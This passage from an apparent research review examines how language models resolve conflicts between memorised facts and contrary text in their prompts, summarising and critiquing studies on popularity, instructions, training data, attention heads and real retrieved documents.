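For the last two forms, Jeripity Venkata changed only the instruction, a design that *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) had already used. When the models were told to use only the document, all five had an acceptance rate of 100%. When they were told to use their own knowledge, the rate was 7.6% for Claude, 6.1% for GPT-5.5, 11.8% for Gemini, 50.6% for Llama and 70.8% for DeepSeek.

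These rates leave out replies that gave neither answer. The separate rates by popularity group include them, so it is possible to work out the counts. Claude accepted 4 of 34 contrary sentences about obscure subjects, 1 of 33 in the middle group and none of 33 about popular subjects. Five acceptances make 7.6% only if the total is 66, which leaves 34 replies of the 100 unaccounted for. The same arithmetic works for the other models:

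| Model | Contrary answer | Memory answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 61 | 34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 77 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 45 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41 | 40 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63 | 26 | 11 |

Jeripity Venkata writes that Claude gave its trained answer 92.4% of the time under this instruction, but the figure over all replies is 61%. Gemini gave neither answer about half the time. Some of these replies may have been refusals or new guesses. Others may be scoring errors, because his matching program ignored words of fewer than six letters and could miss a short surname.

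Popularity still mattered for the two open models. Llama's acceptance fell from 55.9% for obscure subjects to 27.3% for popular ones, and DeepSeek's fell from 76.5% to 39.4%. Neither model's prompt included an earlier answer, so popularity can affect acceptance without one. The closed models rarely accepted contrary sentences. Each accepted four about obscure subjects and at most one about popular subjects, which is too few to establish a slope.

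Models seem to learn to follow such instructions in training. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Knowledge Preference in Language Models*, asked models to answer questions as if a stated falsehood were true. GPT-4o scored 86.5%, while a version of Mistral trained on general instructions scored 28.5%. Training on a few thousand purpose-made examples raised Mistral's score to 89.4%.

### Errors in the paper and the lack of a repeat

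The study is a preprint by a single author, and its text does not always match its results. In the results, GPT-5.5's acceptance rate after an earlier answer is 71.0% for popular facts and 94.6% for obscure ones. The discussion reports 94.6% as the rate for popular facts, and this is the basis for its claim that a false document would almost certainly override the model's knowledge of who directed *Interstellar*.

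The reference list includes Xie and colleagues' paper twice, once correctly and once under a different title, credited to Augenstein and others. This mistake affects the argument because one of the four contradictions that the three regimes are supposed to resolve is between "Augenstein" and Xie. If both references lead to the same paper, that contradiction is just a difference between two experiments Xie and colleagues reported together.

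Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment independently. The nearest thing to a check on the sentence-alone result is *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, in which Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) translated 898 PopQA questions into ten languages and gave six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, one contrary passage for each. On questions that a model had answered correctly without context, it kept the right answer 13.4% of the time on average. A lone contrary passage therefore usually displaced the memory answer here too, though not as completely as with Claude and GPT-5.5. Most of the six models were smaller, and the test had no earlier-turn condition.

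### The same conflict in five tasks

*Task Matters*, by Kaiser Sun, Fan Bai and Mark Dredze, tests instructions on a much larger set of questions, though without measuring popularity. Suppose a model believes that most people in the Indian village of Kodimunai fish for a living, and a passage claims that many work in fields such as IT and medicine. The right response depends on the task:

| Task | Right response |
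|---|---|
| Copy the sentence that answers the question | The sentence about IT and medicine |
| Answer only from the passage | IT and medicine |
| Answer only from its own knowledge | Fishing |
| Combine the passage with its own knowledge | Both answers |
| Answer from two passages that disagree | Both answers |

The researchers kept a question only if the model consistently endorsed one answer and rejected the other. They then used a supporting passage, a plausible contrary one or an implausible one. In a fourth version, GPT-4o added an explanation of why the contrary answer was right. The model itself did not have to produce this rationale. These are the percentages of right responses from the five open models on two of the tasks:

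| Model | Task | Supporting | Plausible contrary | Plausible, with explanation | Implausible contrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Passage only | 65.3 | 28.5 | 42.2 | 38.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Own knowledge | 62.6 | 18.4 | 6.4 | 51.4 |
| OLMo2-7B | Passage only | 56.8 | 48.9 | 47.2 | 55.1 |
| OLMo2-7B | Own knowledge | 55.7 | 11.9 | 7.4 | 31.2 |
| OLMo2-13B | Passage only | 25.9 | 16.0 | 20.2 | 4.8 |
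| OLMo2-13B | Own knowledge | 57.5 | 31.6 | 18.0 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Passage only | 78.8 | 47.2 | 57.4 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Own knowledge | 82.8 | 48.5 | 28.1 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Passage only | 87.4 | 70.2 | 85.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Own knowledge | 76.7 | 25.7 | 4.1 | 48.4 |

When the task called for the model's own knowledge, plausible contrary passages lowered accuracy more than implausible ones in every model. GPT-5.2, the only closed model in the experiment, scored 89.2% with a supporting passage, 71.8% with an implausible contrary one and 33.7% with a plausible contrary one. Adding an explanation made all five open models worse at this task and four of them better at answering from the passage, so explanations generally made models rely more on the context, even when the task called for their own knowledge.

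Plausibility had no such consistent effect when the task was to answer from the passage. Qwen2.5-14B followed plausible passages far more often than implausible ones, while Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B followed implausible ones more often. *Task Matters* reports the largest drop on this task between supporting and implausible passages for GPT-5.2, about 31 points, but the table above shows a drop of 46 points for Qwen2.5-14B.

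The comparison does not isolate plausibility, because the plausible passages came from existing datasets, while GPT-4o wrote the implausible ones under instructions that also told it to remove any explanation. The effect of adding explanations was better controlled, since the researchers also tested the plausible passage repeated until it was about as long as the explained version. Repetition helped models answer from the passage at least as much as the explanation did, but it distracted them less from their own knowledge, so length alone cannot account for how much the explanations distracted them.

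Conflict had little effect on copying, though Mistral-7B scored somewhat higher with implausible passages than with supporting ones. When two passages disagreed, all six models scored 1.8 to 13.2 points higher if the contrary passage was implausible. A full score required reporting both answers, so the higher scores do not mean that the models relied more on the implausible passage.

Stronger instructions did not reliably help. Telling Mistral-7B that it "MUST strictly and exclusively" use its own knowledge raised its accuracy against a plausible contrary passage from 15.3% to 23.1%, but its accuracy with a supporting passage rose by a similar amount. The forceful wording lowered OLMo2-7B's average over all tasks from 44.5% to 30.8%.

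GPT-5.2's 33.7% is far below the 77% of answers that GPT-5.5 gave from memory in Jeripity Venkata's test, under a similar instruction. The two results come from different models and different kinds of prompt. Jeripity Venkata's prompts contained one sentence about a fact with a single correct answer, and warned that the document might be wrong. The prompts in *Task Matters* contained whole passages, often on questions with more than one defensible answer. GPT-5.2's 71.8% with implausible passages is much closer to GPT-5.5's 77%, perhaps because the randomly drawn names in Jeripity Venkata's prompts were often implausible too.

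## Training experiments and interventions inside the model

The evidence on frequency so far is correlational. An experimenter who trains a model from scratch can decide how often each fact appears in the training data and keep everything else the same. If the model then resists contradiction more on the frequent facts, frequency is the cause. Similarly, if researchers switch off one component of a trained model and leave the prompt unchanged, any change in the answer comes from that component.

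### Fifty thousand invented people

In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on biographies of 50,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university and major. The researchers worded every fact in several ways and kept the wording of the test questions out of the training text, so a model could not pass by completing a memorised sentence.

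The researchers tested each model repeatedly during training. In one test, the model answered questions about people in its training data without any context. In another, it was given paragraphs about new people and answered a question about one of them, which measures whether it can use context at all. In the conflict test, it was given a paragraph about a person from the training data, with the facts replaced at random, and answered a question about that person.

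The researchers changed the training text step by step. In the simplest version, each document contained one paragraph, so no fact appeared twice in a document. Models trained on this version learned to recall facts but not to use context, so they could only answer from memory when the context contradicted what they had memorized.

In the next version, each document contained two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people, in shuffled order. A model could now predict the later paragraph about a person by copying from the earlier one, and it learned to do this before it learned to recall facts. When the context contradicted a stored fact, the model continued to follow the context even after its recall had become almost perfect, with an average probability of 99.8% for the right answer.

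Kim and colleagues then introduced errors by replacing 1%, 5% or 10% of the facts in the first paragraph about a person and leaving the second one correct. Even at 1%, the models at first followed the context when it conflicted with their memory, and later switched to memory. The researchers suggest that errors limit how accurate copying can be. With 1% of facts altered, copying gives the right answer about 99% of the time, and recall eventually did slightly better.

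| Training text | Use of context about new people | Answer in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| One paragraph per document | Never learned | Memory |
| Two paragraphs per person | Learned early and kept | Context |
| Two paragraphs, 1% of facts altered | Learned early, then fell to 31.5% | Context at first, then memory |
| The same, with some people much more frequent | 84.0% at the end | Memory for frequent people, context for rare ones |

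The third row shows that as recall improved, these models lost much of their ability to use context, even for people they had never seen. More errors made this worse, and accuracy on new people ended at 14.1% when 10% of the facts were altered. The models' attention had gradually moved from the answer in the context to the name in the question, even though they had nothing to recall about an unfamiliar name.

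### Frequency with and without errors

In the versions described so far, every person was equally frequent. For the last row of the table, Kim and colleagues ranked the people and made the chance of choosing the person at rank r follow a Zipfian distribution:

$$P(r)=\frac{1/r}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}1/k}$$

When N is 50,000, the most frequent 5% of people account for about 74% of all appearances and the rarest 5% for less than 0.5%. On average, a person in the top group appears roughly 160 times as often as one in the bottom group.

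The models came to prefer memory for the top group and continued to prefer context for the bottom group. This is direct evidence for the popularity hypothesis. The invented facts have no natural plausibility and the replacements were all random, so the usual objection that contradictions of famous facts look more absurd does not apply.

The result for rare people also shows that the models had learned at least some of the obscure facts they failed to give in conflicts. They could recall some of these facts without context, but gave those answers less often when the context contradicted them.

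However, frequency did not have this effect on its own. When the researchers kept the unequal frequencies but removed the errors, the models mostly followed the context at every level of confidence. Greater confidence went with greater resistance only when the training data had both unequal frequencies and errors. The models may have learned to follow whichever source had predicted the text better. On this reading, frequency determined which facts they could recall reliably, and the errors made that recall a better predictor than the context. Chen and colleagues had given a similar explanation for their reader's heavy use of passages.

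The errors always presented the altered fact first and the correct one second, so the stored answer was right in every contradiction the model could check. In real text, the newer statement is often right because the world has changed. A corpus with many such updates might lead a model to follow the context even for frequent facts, but Kim and colleagues did not train on one.

The balance between recall and use of context was also easily upset. The models never developed reliable recall with 100,000 or 200,000 equally frequent people, or with a much steeper frequency distribution. With a nearly flat distribution, their use of context decayed.

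### Further training can change the preference

Kim and colleagues looked for the same sequence in two families of real models, Pythia and OLMo, by testing copies saved during training on questions about capitals. Both learned to use context before they could recall capitals reliably, and both later shifted towards memory. This agrees with the small-scale results but does not show that the causes are the same, because nobody varied the errors or frequencies in these models' training text.

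They then trained one finished model from each family further on Tulu, a collection of instructions and responses. Both changed sides:

| Model | Memory answers before | Contrary answers before | Memory answers after | Contrary answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 86.8% | 5.3% | 18.3% | 77.7% |
| OLMo-7B | 55.1% | 38.9% | 21.4% | 71.6% |

Instruction data often rewards answers that stick to the supplied text, which could explain the change and help explain why some chat models of 2026 accept nearly every contrary sentence. But Fouilhé and colleagues found that further training did not shift models in a consistent direction. On capitals, the instruction-trained Ministral-3 models answered from memory 41 percentage points more often than the corresponding base models, while the reasoning versions did so 14 points less often and the Qwen3 chat models 10 points less often. They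 tested every model on raw text without chat formatting, which may have affected the trained versions.

Further training seems to strengthen or weaken a model's preference for memory depending on the text used. In another experiment on the invented biographies, Kim and colleagues trained their small models for 500 more steps on biographies of 1,000 people. Error-free text weakened a preference for memory that the model had already acquired, while text with errors created one in a model that had shown almost none. The preference created this way was stronger for facts in which the model had higher confidence.

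### Strengthening an association in an existing model

*LLMInertia* (2026) tests whether strengthening the co-occurrence associations an existing model has learned makes it less faithful to the prompt. For example, if medical text nearly always mentions a symptom with one disease, a model may name that disease even when the patient record in the prompt points to another. The paper calls this tendency "cognitive inertia".

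Researchers trained models further on text that strengthens chosen associations, then tested them on input that conflicts with those associations. The code in THUMLP's *LLMInertia* repository saves copies of a model during this training so that researchers can compare successive stages with the original. The models followed the input less as the associations grew stronger, whether through more frequent data or more intensive training.

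This is closer to practical use than training on invented biographies because it starts from a full-size language model. However, Kim and colleagues' models sometimes lost the ability to use any context, including text about new people, and heavy training on a narrow set of associations could do similar damage. The experiment would therefore show that a particular association resists contradiction only if the retrained model still followed input about associations that the training left alone.

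The two sets of results seem to conflict on one point, because Kim and colleagues' models kept following the context however well they had learned a fact, as long as their training text contained no errors. The models' different starting points may explain this. An ordinary language model has already been trained on a lot of inconsistent text, so it may have learned to favor strongly memorized facts over the prompt before the extra training begins.

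The proposed remedy probes the model for associations related to the input, writes a reminder that targets them and adds it to the prompt, without changing the model's weights. On the purpose-built datasets, this reduced hallucination rates by up to 35% and improved accuracy by up to 35.68%. The method also helped on four summarisation and question-answering datasets with three models of different sizes.

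### How two answers compete

These training experiments change what a model stores but do not show how it combines a stored answer with one in the prompt. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced that process inside GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, and the larger GPT-J. They used capitals that the model could name without context, then began the prompt with a false sentence, such as "The capital of France is Rome."

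A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers. In each layer, attention heads add information from earlier tokens to that list, and a feed-forward block adds a transformed version of what is already there. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's numbers into a score for every possible next token.

Jin and colleagues switched off one group of components at a time and recorded how far the probability of the model's answer changed. Their results suggest three stages:

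1. In the early layers, feed-forward blocks add information about the words in the prompt. Switching them off had a large effect early on and almost none in the late layers.
2. In the early and middle layers, attention carries the question to the final token. What the question asks for (the capital) arrives first, followed by its subject (France).
3. In the middle and late layers, attention brings the candidate answers to the final token. Some heads bring Paris and others bring Rome.

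In the third stage, when the model answered Paris, preventing the final token from attending to "Rome" raised the probability of Paris, as expected, but preventing it from attending to "France" in the false sentence unexpectedly lowered that probability. So the false sentence also helped the model recall the right answer, because it mentioned the subject.

The heads that bring Paris are *memory heads*, and those that bring Rome are *context heads*. Their outputs add together, so if we ignore a final rescaling step, the balance between the answers is approximately

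$$\ln\frac{p(\text{Rome})}{p(\text{Paris})}\approx C-M+R$$

Here C is what the context heads add to Rome's score relative to Paris's, M is what the memory heads add to Paris's score relative to Rome's, and R is everything else. Suppose R is zero, C is 4 and M is 5. Paris then leads by odds of about 2.7 to 1, which is a 73% chance if these are the only two answers. If M falls to 3, Rome has the 73% chance instead. A moderately weaker stored signal can reverse the answer. On this account, a less popular fact would have a smaller M.

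Jin and colleagues also tried a prompt with a true sentence followed by a false one. GPT-2 XL chose the memory answer 97.6% of the time. In those cases it no longer drew the answer from its stored knowledge of the country but copied it from the true sentence. A copying head can work from the answer alone, without a supporting argument, which may help to explain why Xie and colleagues could cut a supporting passage down to its bare answer without making ChatGPT choose that answer less often. The experiment does not show why the model copied from the true sentence rather than the false one.

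### Removing heads

To find the attention heads that matter most, Jin and colleagues ran the model on a sentence that named a false capital, then ran it again with that capital replaced by a placeholder. They then repeated the first run, replacing one head's output with its output from the placeholder run. The change in the final scores measures that head's contribution to the contrary answer. They used a similar procedure for answers from the model's memory, then set the outputs of selected heads to zero.

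| Model | Facts and form of the false text | Memory answers, unchanged | Contrary answers, unchanged | Memory answers without context heads | Contrary answers without memory heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Capitals, sentence | 59.2% | 40.8% | 97.9% | 68.9% |
| GPT-2 XL | Capitals, document | 47.2% | 52.8% | 93.3% | 91.3% |
| GPT-J | Capitals, sentence | 37.5% | 62.5% | 93.3% | 99.3% |
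| LLaMA2-7B | Capitals, sentence | 46.3% | 53.7% | 98.1% | 97.4% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Capitals, document | 95.5% | 4.0% | 98.0% | 73.4% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Official languages, sentence | 18.8% | 80.3% | 73.7% | 99.9% |

Across eight models, removing context heads raised the average share of memory answers on capitals from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing memory heads raised the average share of contrary answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. The researchers chose the heads using capitals alone, so the result for official languages indicates that some of these heads are involved in recalling or overriding several kinds of fact. The effect of reversing the head in Yu and colleagues' study did not extend to other facts in this way.

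LLaMA2-7B's result with documents does not fit the idea that a fuller passage is more persuasive. The model accepted false sentences 53.7% of the time, but only 4.0% of the time when GPT-3.5 had rewritten them as documents. The documents must have stated the false capital clearly enough, since GPT-2 XL followed them more than half the time. Xie and colleagues found Llama2-7B highly receptive to written passages, so the difference may come from the style of the documents or the format of the prompt.

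Newer models contain similar groups of heads. In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) identified the 100 heads in Llama-3.1-8B that contributed most to answers from a document and the 100 that contributed most to answers from memory. Removing heads from either group made the model worse at the kind of answer that group supported, while removing random heads made little difference. They also studied Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

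The memory and context heads were not fully separate. Removing the memory heads hardly affected answers from documents, but removing the context heads also harmed answers from memory. The researchers suggest that, besides the document, some context heads process the question and instructions, which a model needs to answer from either source.

Feed-forward blocks are involved as well as attention heads. *MemoReason* describes work by Tighidet and colleagues (2025) on entropy neurons, units in these blocks that help suppress copying from context. Removing these neurons changed how models behaved when the context conflicted with information learned in training.

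### A relevance check in Atlas

A contest of strengths assumes that the model has already treated the text as relevant. Farahani and Johansson (2024), in *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, studied that earlier decision in Atlas, a question-answering model that its makers trained together with a search component. They asked for the capital of Sweden after five different sentences, each with the date 1634:

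| Claim about Milan | Country named | Atlas's answer | Probability of that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| It became the official capital | Sweden | Milan | 0.95 |
| It has been the capital | None | Stockholm | 0.51 |
| It became famous | Sweden | Milan | 0.98 |
| It became famous | None | Stockholm | 0.67 |
| It became the official capital | Italy | Stockholm | 0.64 |

Atlas copied Milan when the sentence mentioned Sweden and gave the stored answer otherwise. The third sentence does not say that Milan is a capital, so in this example the check was little more than matching the country's name. However, this example has only five sentences. Over 27 relations, the subject (here, the country) and the words expressing the relation had similar effects on whether Atlas copied.

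To find where this happens, the researchers used causal mediation analysis. They ran Atlas on a true sentence and on the same sentence with the answer replaced, saved an internal result M from the altered run, and inserted it into the true run. If Y is the log of the contrary answer's probability divided by the true answer's, the effect of that internal result is

$$\mathrm{IE}=Y(\text{true text},\,M_{\text{altered}})-Y(\text{true text})$$

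A large value means that this one internal result carries much of the contrary answer. The largest values came from the words of the answer. In another experiment, Farahani and Johansson blurred the subject or relation with random noise and restored parts of the original signal. The early layers mainly processed the subject and relation, and later layers processed the answer. The researchers conclude that Atlas first evaluates whether the text is relevant and then copies from it.

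In Atlas, feed-forward blocks contributed more to copying than attention did, which differs from Jin and colleagues' account. Atlas reads the text with one network and writes the answer with another, and the researchers think the feed-forward blocks translate between the two. They caution that Atlas learned from retrieved passages of uneven quality, so a general chat model may judge relevance differently.

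### Heads that change roles

A direct challenge to the division into memory heads and context heads comes from Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*. They tested a Gemma model of about two billion parameters on capitals, using both a single false sentence and a coherent false paragraph. They took the four heads whose removal most increased the contrary answer's probability after a single sentence, then removed the same heads when the model had read a paragraph:

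| Head removed | Change in contrary answer, sentence | Change in contrary answer, paragraph | Change in memory answer, sentence | Change in memory answer, paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

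Two of the four heads supported the memory answer when the model was given a sentence, but supported the contrary answer when it was given a paragraph. (The paper calls all four "context heads", but by Jin and colleagues' definition, a head that supports the memory answer is a memory head.) A coherent passage can therefore change which answer a head supports, as well as add support for the contrary answer. The experiment does not isolate the effect of coherence, because the paragraphs were also longer and more detailed than the sentences.

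Li, Chen and Tong also switched off larger parts of the model. Removing almost any layer lowered the memory answer's probability when there was no conflict and raised it after a coherent paragraph. They treat this as further evidence that roles depend on the input, but the starting probabilities offer a simpler explanation. The memory answer's probability usually has little room to rise without a conflict, because it starts high, and it had little room to fall after a coherent paragraph, where it started at only 0.03. Crude damage to the model could therefore cause both changes, whatever the removed component's role. The reversals of individual heads are harder to explain this way, since the other two heads did not reverse.

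The effects of removing individual heads also did not add up when several were removed together. After a coherent paragraph, removing the best head raised the memory answer's probability from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the top few raised it to 0.24. Removing more, up to the tenth-ranked head, lowered it to 0.14. Later heads use the output of earlier ones, so changing an early head can alter what a later one does.

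Their own method, JuICE, keeps only heads that push the answer in the desired direction for every type of conflict tested. It runs the model once and saves those heads' outputs, then runs it again and adds scaled copies of them. The researchers report that this almost completely reversed the models' tendency to give the contrary answer, even after coherent paragraphs. This suggests that a stored answer can remain in a model that would have accepted the contrary text without the intervention.

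### From small models to large ones

Kim and colleagues' network has eight layers, and its stated dimensions imply only about 25 million parameters outside the vocabulary table. The facts it was trained on are unrelated to one another. Real language models can partly infer a fact from others, such as a novelist's language from her country, so they may firmly store a fact that has few direct mentions. The small models show that frequent mentions of a fact can make a model resist contradiction, and that this resistance can require contradictions in the training text. These results are of little use for estimating how many mentions a model trained on trillions of words would need to resist contradiction.

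Studies of model components include larger models, but they mostly test short answers such as capitals. The broad order of events inside the network seems fairly general. Fouilhé and colleagues converted each layer's intermediate results into word probabilities. In all the model families they examined, the probabilities of the contrary answer and the answer from memory separated clearly only in the second half of the network. Findings about particular attention heads are less dependable because a head's role can change with the form of the passage. All of this work needs access to a model's internals, which outside researchers do not have for GPT-5.5 or Claude.

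None of these studies measures whether memory heads contribute more for popular facts than for obscure ones. Kim and colleagues come closest. They found that, without context, the right answer had a much higher probability for people mentioned more often, but this measures the model's output, which combines the work of every component. The head reversal by Yu and colleagues removed the effect of frequency, which is consistent with a stronger memory signal for frequently mentioned countries but does not establish one.

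Researchers could use existing data to test directly whether the internal signal grows with popularity among facts the model already knows. Farahani and Johansson took some of their questions from PopQA and kept only those that Atlas answered correctly with and without context. The test would involve splitting such questions by popularity and measuring each head's contribution to the memory answer before and after a contrary sentence.

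## Conflicts in documents written by people

Researchers wrote or altered nearly all the contrary passages described so far in order to contradict a model. A search engine returns pages that people wrote for other reasons, and when such a page contradicts a model's stored answer, the page is often right. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, looked for conflicts of this kind in six existing sets of questions that come with passages, including Natural Questions, TriviaQA and NewsQA. They worked in three steps:

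1. Each model answered every question without the passage.
2. The researchers discarded the answers that were correct, as well as those that did not contradict the passage, such as answers that were only too broad.
3. The model answered the remaining questions again, this time with the passage.

For every question kept after the second step, the model's answer from memory was wrong and the passage contained the right one. For example, when asked what disease Nikola Tesla contracted in 1873, a model answered malaria, but the correct answer, given in the passage, was cholera. For Llama2-7B, 54% of Natural Questions and 82% of NewsQA were kept.

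The models rarely kept their wrong answers. These are averages over the six sets:

| Model | Kept the wrong memory answer | Gave the right answer | Gave another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 1.6% | 77.0% | 21.3% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2.2% | 77.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3.5% | 80.6% | 15.9% |

The first two columns imply memorization ratios of about 2% to 4%, close to the 3.7% for ChatGPT when Xie and colleagues showed it two contrary passages written for the purpose. Near-total acceptance is therefore not limited to invented text.

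The last column overstates the models' errors. Kortukov and colleagues read about 100 of Mixtral's wrong answers classed as "other" on Natural Questions. Of these, 42 were in the wrong format, 10 were alternative correct answers, and 13 were correct where the dataset was wrong.

Two features of the design made acceptance likely. For four of the six sets, the prompt included an instruction to answer "by extracting information directly from the context", and the models Jeripity Venkata tested accepted every contrary sentence under a similar instruction. The second step also removed every fact that the model could answer correctly from memory, so the remaining memory answers were probably weaker than average. Kortukov and colleagues did not measure popularity or coherence, and their results provide little evidence about whether a real page can displace a firmly stored, correct answer.

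### When the right passage also mentions the wrong answer

Real documents that contradict a model's remembered answer often mention that answer, which a passage written to contradict the model need not do. For example, when asked who the main performer was at the Super Bowl halftime show, a model answered Beyoncé from memory. The passage given for that question says that Coldplay headlined, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as special guests.

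Llama2-7B's wrong answer from memory appeared in about 9% of the Natural Questions passages. The model kept that answer 8.8 percentage points more often when the passage mentioned it. It kept the answer in 1.4% of cases overall, so the rate must have been about 9% with a mention and 0.6% without one. Across the six datasets, the difference ranged from 4 to 11 points for Llama2-7B and from 2 to 10 for Mixtral.

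To test whether the mention was the cause, the researchers replaced the first token of the wrong answer with a space. The rate at which Llama2-7B kept its answer on Natural Questions fell from 1.4% to 0.7%, but right answers did not become more common, so the model mostly exchanged one wrong answer for another. Some of these errors were probably ordinary misreadings.

A reverse test added the wrong answer, labelled "Unrelated text", after the passage. Llama2-7B then kept that answer 12.5% of the time on Natural Questions, and its rate of right answers fell from 79.6% to 70.1%. Llama2-70B was less affected. Its rate of keeping the wrong answer rose by an average of 4.8 points over the six datasets, compared with 7.9 for the 7B model.

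Kortukov and colleagues call this *parametric bias* and suggest that it could explain why models favoured memory when Xie and colleagues showed them passages on both sides. This is plausible because a bare mention of the memory answer was enough to make ChatGPT favour it in those tests. But neither test shows that models favour the name because they remember it. Any name of the right type, placed just before the question, might have the same effect. Adding a different wrong name under the same label would distinguish between the two explanations.

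The problem is probably common on the live web. The researchers selected questions whose answers change over time from a regularly updated question set, FreshQA, and searched each source page for the answers the models gave from memory. Depending on the model, 23% to 34% of these answers appeared on the page, and 44% to 62% of those that appeared were wrong. For example, a page about a political office names former holders as well as the current one, so the page that should correct an outdated answer also gives it some support.

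### Evidence from fact-checking

Those tests always supplied a passage that contained the answer. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) did not require this in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They collected 1,329 claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated, and paired each with the summary from the fact-checking article and up to four passages from Google and Bing results. Paid annotators then judged whether each passage supported or refuted the claim.

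The result is DRUID, a dataset of 5,490 claim-passage pairs. About 32% of the passages refute the claim and 17% support it, while 50% do not settle it. In the synthetic datasets that Hagström and colleagues used for comparison, every passage takes a side. One was CounterFact, which fills templates with true or false facts, and the other was ConflictQA, the dataset of Xie and colleagues. The text also differs:

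| Property of the passages | CounterFact | ConflictQA | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in characters | 45 | 570 | 745 |
| Share of the claim's words that reappear | 93% | 76% | 66% |
| Passages with hedging words | 0.06% | 15% | 37% |
| Perplexity for Llama 3.1 8B | 173 | 7.6 | 16 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. The template sentences have far higher perplexity than real web text and the ConflictQA passages have lower perplexity, so neither kind of laboratory passage matches real text on this measure.

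Hagström and colleagues' figures only partly support their description of knowledge conflicts as rare in retrieved data. Conflicts were not rare among the supporting passages in DRUID, where Llama's own verdict on the claim contradicted 58% of them, compared with 97% of the supporting passages in CounterFact and 71% of the refuting passages in ConflictQA. But supporting passages make up only a sixth of DRUID, and half of its passages settle nothing, so they cannot conflict with a verdict. Fact-checkers also choose doubtful claims, so the rate for ordinary searches may be very different.

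### Measuring how far a passage moves a verdict

The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia-6.9B whether each claim was true or false, with "None" as a third option, before and after showing the passage. If the probability of one verdict changes from p to p′, they rescale the change by how far it could have gone:

$$\Delta=\begin{cases}\dfrac{p'-p}{1-p} & \text{if } p'\ge p\\[2ex]\dfrac{p'-p}{p} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

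The accumulated context usage (ACU) score is the average of the three rescaled changes, each counted as positive if it goes in the direction the passage supports. It should therefore lie between −1 and 1.

In one CounterFact example, the claim puts the Danish Outdoor Council's headquarters in Perth, while the passage puts it in Copenhagen. After Llama read the passage, the probability of "False" rose from 0.69 to 0.84, "None" fell from 0.17 to 0.15, and "True" fell from 0.14 to 0.01. The score's three terms are 0.48, 0.12 and 0.93, which average 0.51. The paper reports 1.51 for this example, roughly their sum, so its other scores may also range from −3 to 3.

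On the synthetic data, both models used supporting passages much more than refuting ones. Refuting passages often moved the probabilities in the opposite direction to the evidence, which the researchers call context repulsion. This was strongest on ConflictQA, whose refuting passages are the kind that Xie and colleagues' models mostly accepted, so the differences in task and models evidently matter a great deal. On DRUID, repulsion was rare, and supporting passages had less effect than on the synthetic data.

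Hagström and colleagues conclude that synthetic data inflates the use of context. That fits the supporting passages, but Llama's averages over all passages depend on the prompt:

| Prompt for Llama | CounterFact | ConflictQA | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| With three worked examples | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Without examples | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.34 |

Llama used real evidence more than synthetic evidence when the prompt included worked examples, but less when it didn't. The researchers had tuned the prompt with worked examples on samples from DRUID, which may have favoured that dataset. DRUID's average also includes the inconclusive passages, for which the correct verdict is "None".

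### Features that did not predict use

Hagström and colleagues then correlated the score with features of the passages, such as length, readability, perplexity, hedging, and overlap with the claim. On DRUID, no feature had more than a limited correlation with the score, although Du and colleagues had found effects of assertive wording in template sentences. References to outside sources had little correlation with the score. Overlap with the claim had the strongest correlation for supporting passages in ConflictQA, but a weak one in DRUID. Augenstein, a co-author, later said that models prioritise passages similar to the query, which fits the ConflictQA result better than the DRUID result.

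The source of a passage mattered more than these features. Both models made more use of refuting passages when they came from fact-checking sites, perhaps partly because such passages may include the verdict. Llama made less use of long refuting passages in both DRUID and ConflictQA. This fits poorly with the idea that more detail makes a passage more persuasive, at least for judging claims.

A weakly correlated feature may still have an effect, because the effects of features that occur together may cancel out. For example, a careful article may be direct, which helps, but also long, which seems to hurt. Hagström and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis cannot establish causes. They did not measure popularity. Perplexity and readability are poor substitutes for coherence, because a fluent passage can contradict itself.

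### Disputed questions and the pull of relevance

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, combined real web pages with controlled edits. GPT-4 wrote disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and the researchers searched Google for pages on each side. They kept the 512 tokens of each page that were most relevant to the question. A model read one passage for "Yes" and one for "No", in both orders, and had to choose one answer. A passage's win rate is the share of pairings in which the model gave that passage's answer.

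A text's similarity to the question, measured by comparing numerical representations of the two, correlated strongly with the win rate for every model except GPT-4. Readability and variety of vocabulary did not correlate with the win rate, and perplexity had at most a small effect.

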